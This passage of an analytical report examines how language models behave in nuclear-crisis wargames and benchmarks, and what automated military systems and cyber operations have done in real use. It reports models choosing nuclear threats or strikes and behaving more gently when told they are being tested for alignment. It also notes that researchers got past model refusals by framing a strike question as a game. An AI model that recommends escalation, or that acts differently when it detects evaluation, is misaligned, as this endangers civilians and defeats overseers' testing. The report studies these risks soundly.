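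In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers in which it chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

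The models' answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and the share ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On about a quarter of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

The country a model advised affected its choices more than alarming language did. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

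The results on the other topics show how much a fixed list of options can mislead. Choosing from the fixed list, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms control about 70 per cent of the time. But when the researchers repeated a small sample with "none of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

### Why the two tests disagree

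The rates differ partly because the benchmark reports shares of answers and the tournament reports shares of games, and a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn, independently of other turns, would have about a 28 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, about the length of an average game. With a 5 per cent chance per turn, this would rise to 56 per cent.

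Some of Payne's figures can be converted to rates per choice. The models made 616 choices, excluding the last turn of each game. By one of his counts, 28 of these, or about 5 per cent, were at the tactical level or above. Another 240 were nuclear moves below that level, so nuclear moves of all kinds made up about 44 per cent. The tournament's models therefore chose nuclear threats at least twice as often as the benchmark's did, but the difference in actual use was much smaller than it appears from the headline figures. These rates are approximate because they omit the last turns, when the models made some of their most extreme choices.

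The remaining difference probably arises because the tournament had an opponent and a winner, which the benchmark lacks. A model that showed restraint in the tournament lost territory, while each benchmark question stands alone and no opponent can take advantage of a cautious answer.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) went further in the same direction by removing every disadvantage of nuclear use. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side on the last move of a board game. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate, and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and the tournament had games with and without a deadline, so one model can be compared under four sets of conditions.

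| Test | Conditions | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | One recommendation, no opponent and no winner | Under 2% of answers |
| Tournament, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a rival | One case in six |
| Tournament, with deadline | The last turn decides the winner | Eight games in eight |
| Board game | Last move, victory certain, no retaliation | 93% to 100% of answers |

The rows are scored differently, but the range is too wide for scoring alone to explain. How often GPT-5.2 chooses a nuclear strike depends largely on what the instructions and rules reward, so it has no single rate of nuclear use.

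### Japanese prompts and other ways to change the answer

Touchent mainly studied the effect of language. He had the models play the same board game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of model, language and situation. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 per cent of the time in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already certain to win without a launch, it launched 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. When only a launch could avoid defeat, Japanese made little difference, with 97 per cent against 90. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate when it was already winning fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese, but five other models launched nearly every time or showed no clear drop in Japanese.

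A second experiment separated the language of the question from the language in which Claude reasoned. When the question was in English, Claude launched 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons contain more about victims and moral duty than English ones, and that Claude draws on them when it reasons in Japanese. Consistent with this, Claude often brought up the "moral cost" in Japanese, although the question did not mention it. But nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the training data to check this explanation.

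Switching languages is not a reliable safeguard. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 53 to 100 per cent in the same situation when the language changed to French or Portuguese. The study did not test Russian or Chinese, so it does not show whether a model advising Moscow or Beijing would be more or less restrained than the same model advising Washington.

Elbaum and Panter looked for simpler ways to reduce escalation. They replayed Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800.

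| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

No nuclear attacks occurred with the instruction about de-escalation, although there had been only about six in ten simulations without it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The effects are large for such small changes and, encouragingly, telling a model to think about de-escalation did much more than giving it a summary of the research.

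Their conclusion is broader than the evidence, though. They tested one model, with ten runs for each change, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that simply conceded would have scored well. A careless or aggressive user could probably raise the score just as easily with a different 50 words.

### Comparisons with people

None of these tests can show whether a human player would have done better. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, giving six models the same briefings and options as groups of business students in American universities. Three of the four simulations covered international crises, over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, in two rounds each. The fourth was a single-round exercise about a wildfire.

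The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and by the second round the models did hardly better than that. Every model also chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first, while giving explanations that stressed stability and cooperation. The students' choices became harsher too, but by less.

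Students are not officials, and the second round provided only 45 decisions. Still, this is poor support for using models in place of people, especially in a crisis that develops over several turns. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by using models to explore theories of conflict without claiming that the models behave like leaders or states. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) proposes a stricter test: simulated groups must reproduce both the decision human groups reach and how much their members still disagree afterwards. Reproducing the disagreement matters for crises because a dissenting adviser may stop a bad decision.

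### Newer models and the effect of being tested

Developers have since replaced all three of the tournament's models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when Payne published. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tournament with their successors. Newer versions have also overtaken the leading American models in the benchmark.

In the most recent related study, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 20 models in August and September, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence at the start, "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 26.8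 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which fact influenced the models most. The chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models most without the sentence, while civilian casualties influenced 12 most with it. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, as the weight they gave to civilian casualties did not clearly increase across the models.

Chupilkin's scenarios had no nuclear options, so they cannot show whether newer models would do better in the tournament. But they raise doubts about every study of this kind, because a model that recognises a test may behave more gently than it would in real use. A model can also behave more aggressively in a test. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, so he described the task as a game to get all nine to take part. Some of the launches in his study and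 in the tournament may therefore have come from models that treated the exercise as a game.

### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to be part of a decision-support system with its own instructions, documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the basic models they tested. A sensible buyer would therefore test the finished system many times, in many versions of the same crisis. Even that might not be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use.

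The instability may matter more for real advisers than the rates of nuclear use. If a model suggests a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and five officers separately put the same question to it, there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will receive that suggestion. An official who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model suggests one, then present the answer as independent support. Someone who knew about the problem could instead ask several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning.

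The frequent nuclear threats in the benchmark could also matter even if no one acts on them. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that readily suggests such threats will make them seem normal. Slovic and Lin's experiment gives some support to this concern, because participants accepted a smaller nuclear strike more readily when they saw it beside a larger one. But officials might equally find a model's threat absurd and trust the model less afterwards. Researchers could test this by giving some officials a model's advice in a simulated crisis, giving others none, and comparing their decisions.

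## What automated military systems have done in use

Armed forces already use automated systems in combat, so there are real mistakes to study as well as simulated ones. They use these systems in at least three ways, and each leaves a different decision to a person.

| Use | Example | What the system does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Maven Smart System (United States) | Finds, ranks and proposes targets | Whether to strike |
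| Weapons that select targets | Patriot in automatic mode (United States) | Identifies a target and fires | Whether to switch the mode on, and whether to stop a shot |
| Nuclear command and control | Perimeter (Soviet Union, then Russia) | Looks for nuclear explosions, tests communications and relays launch orders | Whether to launch, though accounts differ |

### The Patriot errors of 2003

Some of the best-documented mistakes are more than twenty years old and involved no modern AI. Patriot, an American air defence missile system, fires only with an operator's approval in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and identification is much harder. Hawley,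 a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, calls its rules "brittle", meaning they cope badly with anything unusual.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told crews not to use its automatic mode. But a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched the mode on against Iraqi missiles in 1991. After the war, the army was confident in it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this confidence, but it had no effect.

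During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still in transit, so it was working alone. Its newly trained crew fired in what they took to be self-defence. Commanders then added a safeguard, which failed within days:

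1. Batteries put their launchers on standby, to give officers time for a second look, but stayed in automatic mode.
2. Electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
3. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare.
4. Once a launcher was ready, the automatic mode fired at the false track.
5. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but it did find a US Navy F-18, and destroyed it.

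An officer did give an order in the middle of this chain, without knowing or remembering that it would amount to an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted three aircrew killed in the two incidents. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and almost certainly stopped at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. But two of the 11 targets it fired at were friendly, so 18 per cent of its engagements were mistakes. As in the false-alarm example, the share was high because real attacks were rare.

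After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The army changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system's output, but Hawley found that it had not lengthened their training much. He concluded that people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. American policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but in his experience this often meant little more than having someone at the console.

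Hawley had a reason to stress the army's faults, because it had ignored his advice. But the Defense Science Board also found that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control. The mistakes led to inquiries because the victims were allies. If the F-18 had been Russian or Chinese, its loss would have been accidental escalation.

### AI and targeting in the Iran war

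Errors by a decision-support system are harder to trace because the system does not fire anything itself. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user then checks the target, compares the time, distance and fuel involved in reaching it with different aircraft or missiles, and orders the strike from the same screen. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting team of more than 2,000.

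Maven also includes a language model, until now Anthropic's Claude, which lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns in thousands of detections. During the war with Iran, Maven and the model together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Washington Post* sources quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", though DefenseScoop, an American defence news site, noted that he did not name the AI systems involved.

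American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably chosen many of these targets beforehand, so the rate does not measure how long anyone spent checking each one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. More than 2,000 of them were command-and-control sites. In a war against a nuclear power, these are the kind of target most likely to be entangled with nuclear forces.

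The first day's targets included a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. Explanations of AI's role in the strike have changed.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials who blamed the strike on people working with old data. That summer, CNN's Zachary Cohen reported on the inquiry in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writing that senior commanders in a hurry to supply targets had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date.

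In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry also blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to an American newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV relayed further details from the American press. Intelligence analysts had noticed by 2019 that the site was no longer military, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

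Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

These accounts are compatible. The data were wrong, commanders ignored warnings about them, and some staff seem to have assumed that the software would catch such errors. That assumption is a form of automation bias, even if the software worked as its makers intended. But the inquiry remains unpublished, so nobody outside it can say how much difference the assumption made.

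Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help, because software is good at comparing thousands of old and new photographs, but it will help less if the software can't access the relevant records. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied two other military tasks and found that the main obstacle to such systems was access to data, much of which was kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

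### Semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has widely used drones that can finish an attack without their pilot. Typically the pilot chooses a vehicle on a screen, and software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A person still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack once the link is lost.

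Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, said in an interview carried by Air Force Times that "the main problem was not the AI" in the Minab strike. He had no inside knowledge, but thought the missiles had almost certainly flown to the coordinates they were given. The same kind of error is possible with his own drones, because better guidance makes a drone more likely to hit the target its pilot has chosen, even if that target is the wrong one.

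### Attacks on nuclear-related sites in Russia and Pakistan

Three recent attacks came close to what deterrence theorists fear, because they reached bases or sensors connected with nuclear weapons.

| Attack | Sites | Evidence of AI or autonomy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine on Russia, May 2024 | Early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk | None published | No known nuclear response |
| Ukraine on Russia, June 2025 | Long-range bombers at several air bases | Remote pilots, with AI as a back-up | Conventional missile and drone attacks |
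| India on Pakistan, May 2025 | Air bases, including Nur Khan | AI in targeting intelligence, but no evidence that it chose these bases | Conventional strikes, then a ceasefire |

Ukrainian drones attacked Russian radars at Armavir and Orsk that watch for incoming nuclear missiles. A country planning a first strike might well try to blind such radars. Bivens (2026), in *Ukraine and Our Wildly Reckless Flirtation With a Nuclear War*, writes that the drones briefly disabled the radars, and quotes the MIT physicist Theodore Postol, who called the attacks "the dumbest thing Ukraine can do". Satellite pictures showed damage at Armavir, but the damage at Orsk is less clear. Bivens also calls the drones "US-guided" but gives no evidence, and American officials told the *Washington Post* at the time that the attacks worried them. A radar station does not move, so a drone needs only its coordinates,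 not software that can recognise it.

Russia's nuclear doctrine lists an attack on facilities needed for nuclear retaliation among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Moscow therefore had a written justification for a nuclear response but did not respond that way. Six months later it widened the doctrine to also mention a mass launch of drones across its border. The change probably had more to do with Western long-range missiles than with the radars, but Russia could now more easily treat a future drone attack as grounds for nuclear use.

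The attack on the bombers, Operation Spider's Web, used small drones that Ukrainian agents had hidden in trucks and driven deep into Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit about a third of Russia's bombers that carry cruise missiles. American officials put the number destroyed at around ten. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones remotely and that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. AI may have kept some of the drones in the attack, but people had chosen the bases and the aircraft months before. The attack did not hit Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, so Russia's second-strike capability was never in doubt.

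India's attack is the most relevant of the three, because both countries have nuclear weapons. In an editorial for the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with targeting plans made by AI could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He says India "launched such an attack" in 2025, but he names no site and gives no evidence about the weapons.

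The best-documented candidate is Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad that India hit on 10 May. It is about a mile from the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. There were rumours of a strike on suspected nuclear storage tunnels in the Kirana Hills, but an Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation leak. Kimball is right if "nuclear-related" includes a base near the headquarters, but there is no public evidence that autonomous weapons carried out the attack. India relied heavily on cruise missiles, which fly to targets that people have programmed.

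India did use AI elsewhere in the fighting. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, reports an Indian officer's statement that an AI targeting system had been 94 per cent accurate. This does not establish that one strike in 17 was potentially wrong, as the paper infers, because people may have discarded some of the system's errors before anyone fired and missed others that the test did not count. The figure also comes from the side that used the system. In the hours after the strikes of 10 May, an AI-generated recording spread online in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. There is no public evidence that either government acted on it.

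Pakistan's most frightening problem was working out whether an Indian cruise missile approaching Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, later said the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to do so. Faster software could perhaps have classified the missile's flight, but it could not have detected what was inside the warhead. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons. Khawaja Muhammad Asif, the defence minister who had responded to an invented Israeli threat in 2016, then denied that a meeting was planned. Pakistan struck Indian bases with conventional weapons, and a ceasefire began the same day.

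### AI in nuclear forces

Computers have run parts of the nuclear forces since the 1960s. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the American system for sending launch orders, in which a person must start the process and machines then carry the order to the crews. These older systems follow fixed rules and do not learn from data. American policy in 2022 was to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" means the policy covers the warnings that come before a launch order as well as the order itself, but the policy does not exclude AI from preparing those warnings.

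Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear AI was not then a Pentagon priority, but they say work continues in some areas, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. Both have studied the subject for years, and Scharre once worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons. Kimball, however, writes that the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces are "racing" to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. He names no nuclear system, so Scharre and Depp's more specific account is the better guide to American practice.

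The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because nuclear decisions depend on information from ordinary military systems. In a war with China, a president would probably see an account of events that Maven had helped to assemble, even if the nuclear command system itself used no AI.

Much less is known about Russia and China. Russia has Perimeter and is testing the Poseidon torpedo, which would have to steer itself because radio barely penetrates seawater. There is no public proof that either uses machine learning. Nazir and Imtiaz cite research by SIPRI, a Swedish peace institute, on Chinese naval AI that helps run warships and evaluate threats, and on similar Indian work for ships that can carry nuclear weapons. They present this as part of a race to put AI into nuclear infrastructure, but software that manages a ship may have nothing to do with its nuclear weapons. The study of Chinese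 military AI requests found none about nuclear decisions.

### Testing, review and the new Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is a 2012 directive, revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Despite its definitions, nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

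The special review by senior officials would have missed the two worst errors above. It exempts defences such as Patriot, which an operator supervises while they protect a base from sudden attack. It also does not cover Maven, because Maven is not a weapon and a person formally selects the target. Both must still pass ordinary military testing, but testing the software alone might not reveal that users expect it to do something it cannot.

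Private companies also set limits. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop these terms in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. The dispute is in court, but it suggests that a supplier's rules are a weak safeguard when the government can choose another supplier.

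In June President Trump ordered the armed forces and the security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A year earlier Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half. AI has so far been adopted more slowly because it is hard to test, but a smaller office could make that difficulty easier to ignore.

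In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command needs approval from Congress, but the memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no law was passed.

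The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons. The mission statement does not mention testing or escalation, though that might be expected in a short statement. A single headquarters could improve safety by setting common standards and sharing accident reports, but it could also spread one faulty design through all the services.

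### The limits of a clean record

Military AI has not caused any known escalation between great powers. The closest known case is the chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026. If the ship had been intercepted, the mistake might have started a crisis with China that neither government had chosen.

Most of the evidence comes from wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation for American targeting errors, nor could Ukraine for Russian attacks. The main exception is the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which lasted only four days. No two great powers have yet fought each other with AI-assisted forces, so nobody knows how their systems would interact.

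A short record is weak evidence of safety, even if it is complete. As a hypothetical example, suppose nuclear powers had used AI in five serious crises with one another, and AI had a 20 per cent chance of causing an escalation in each. The chance that AI caused no escalation in any of the five would still be about one in three.

The record is also almost certainly incomplete. Investigators finished a first version of the Minab report in April, but the public has still not seen it, even though the strike left ruins that anyone could photograph. A false warning inside a nuclear headquarters would leave no such evidence. The most detailed American account of the Soviet air alert of November 1983 did not appear until 2021.

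## Cyber operations and political interference

Governments have used computers against one another for about forty years, so cyber operations have a longer record than military AI, though secrecy leaves gaps in both records. The danger of war depends on what a hacker is trying to do, but people call almost any hacking a cyber attack. Spying copies information and leaves the victim's systems working. Sabotage disables the systems or feeds them false data. Influence operations try to change opinions, usually with stolen, forged or misleading material.

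| Activity | How it could make war more likely | How it could make war less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | The victim mistakes the spy for a saboteur, or fears that stolen locations will guide missiles | A government learns that its rival is not preparing to attack |
| Sabotage | It disables warning or command systems, or the victim answers with force | It gives a government a less violent option than bombing |
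| Influence | It deepens hostility, or a forgery makes an attack seem imminent | Accurate information corrects a rival's fears |

Spying can calm tensions between rivals. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists a better understanding of an adversary's intentions among the possible benefits of cyber espionage. A KGB officer who could read the White House's internal messages in 1983 would have had much better evidence of American intentions than the blood drives he was told to count under RYaN.

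### The AIDS story and the film WarGames

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in Delhi, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army biological research centre in Maryland. The story attracted little notice for two years. In September 1985 the KGB told the Bulgarian security service that it was working to convince foreigners that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments. A Soviet weekly revived the story the next month, citing the *Patriot*. Jakob Segal, a retired East German biologist, supplied a scientific-looking argument, and by 1987 the story had appeared in some 80 countries.

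The United States protested and warned that the campaign would harm joint medical research. Soviet scientists disowned the story in 1987, and the head of Russian foreign intelligence admitted the KGB's part in 1992. The campaign damaged America's reputation without bringing war any closer. It may also have harmed Moscow, because frequent lying makes a government's stated fears harder to believe.

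American worries about hacking also date from the summer of 1983. In the film *WarGames*, a teenager dials into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and almost starts a war while thinking he is playing a game. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend of its release. A few days later he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, the chairman replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

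Fifteen months after seeing the film, Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (White House, 1984). It set a national policy for protecting the government's computers and communications, which new electronics were merging into a single system. It also put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of securing government computers. Congress objected to giving a military intelligence agency so much control over unclassified information, and in 1987 it limited the NSA to technical advice on civilian systems (EPIC, *Computer Security Act of 1987*).

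From 1986, a group of West German hackers broke into American military and research computers and sold what they found to the KGB. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, caught them by investigating a 75-cent accounting error. Nobody has shown that the hackers reached the systems that controlled nuclear weapons.

### Interference in elections

Russia combined spying with an influence campaign in the American election of 2016. Its military intelligence service stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, then arranged their publication. A company in St Petersburg ran thousands of social media accounts under fake American identities. In response, Barack Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, cut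 the company off from the internet.

The interference probably changed fewer minds than many people feared. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues published a study of American Twitter users who had seen posts from the company's accounts. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. They did not study the stolen emails, which newspapers and television discussed for weeks.

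In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court cancelled a presidential election after the first round, when the intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok for a little-known candidate sympathetic to Russia. This was one of the most drastic responses any government has made to suspected interference, but it affected Romania's own election and was not a retaliation against Russia.

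Governments have responded to influence operations with expulsions, sanctions and small cyber operations, but none has used force. Influence operations can still make a later crisis harder to settle. In 2017, largely because of Russia's election interference, Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, which took away a concession he might have offered Moscow in a negotiation.

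### Intrusions into infrastructure and American operations

Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015. Russia has launched many cyber attacks on Ukraine since the full-scale invasion of 2022, but they have been much less important than missiles and drones. *The war that redefined cyber war* (Torres-Soriano, 2026) found that even the most destructive attacks had temporary, reversible and local effects. Hackers also attacked Polish energy systems at the end of 2025, and Polish officials blamed Russia. That attack could have affected heating for almost half a million customers, according to *A Cyber Operations Defence of the ‘Soft’ Sciences*, from the British defence institute RUSI.

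China's best-known cyber intrusions have not yet caused damage. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had entered energy, water and transport networks, in some cases at least five years earlier, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a future conflict. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) had already described how discovering such preparations during a crisis might lead the United States or China to use force. The victim would struggle to distinguish these preparations from ordinary spying.

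The United States used to say almost nothing about its own cyberattacks. It has begun to say more, although officials still give few details. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) reports that in June 2025 American hackers helped to stop Iran from firing at the aircraft that bombed three of its nuclear sites. The hackers attacked a device, such as a router or server, on a separate military system connected to the fortified sites, so they did not have to break into the sites themselves. Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* reports that in March 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said cyber and space operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors at the start of the new war.

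The case of Venezuela is less clear. Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Trump attributed this to "a certain expertise that we have". Cyber Command told Axios that it was proud to have supported the operation, but did not say that it had caused the blackout (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three substations, which experts thought could explain the outages. A Venezuelan engineer said that power returned within minutes in a few areas, as it might after a cyber attack, but took a couple of hours to return in the others. Hackers may have blinded radars or studied the grid beforehand, but the raid is weak evidence that they can black out a city on their own.

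Neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, welcomed both operations as a sign that the armed forces no longer treated cyber weapons as exotic and dangerous, but told The Record that she would not draw conclusions about China from them. Disabling Iranian air defences protected American bombers. In a war with China, the same method could disable sensors that also warn Beijing of a nuclear attack.

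### Why states have rarely answered with force

The strongest argument that cyber operations rarely escalate comes from counts of past incidents. A paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, examined 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber reply within a year, and 54 of those replies were minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the more serious replies were American operations against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Just 11 of the 272 operations won even a temporary political concession, and all 11 were combined with other kinds of pressure.

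Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the data, which covers 433 incidents up to 2020. Spying made up 61 per cent, simple disruption 28 per cent and more serious damage about 11 per cent. The researchers rated each incident's severity from one to ten, with ten meaning mass death, and none scored above six.

One reason for this restraint is that governments often need a long time to identify an attacker, and may not have a suitable cyber weapon ready when they do. Another is that the damage is usually repairable, so leaders are under less pressure to avenge it. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) concludes that cyber weapons are poor tools for escalating a conflict. They can also substitute for more destructive attacks. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, floods of traffic knocked out Turkish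 bank and government websites, which the Cato paper describes as preferable to Russian missiles hitting Turkish bases.

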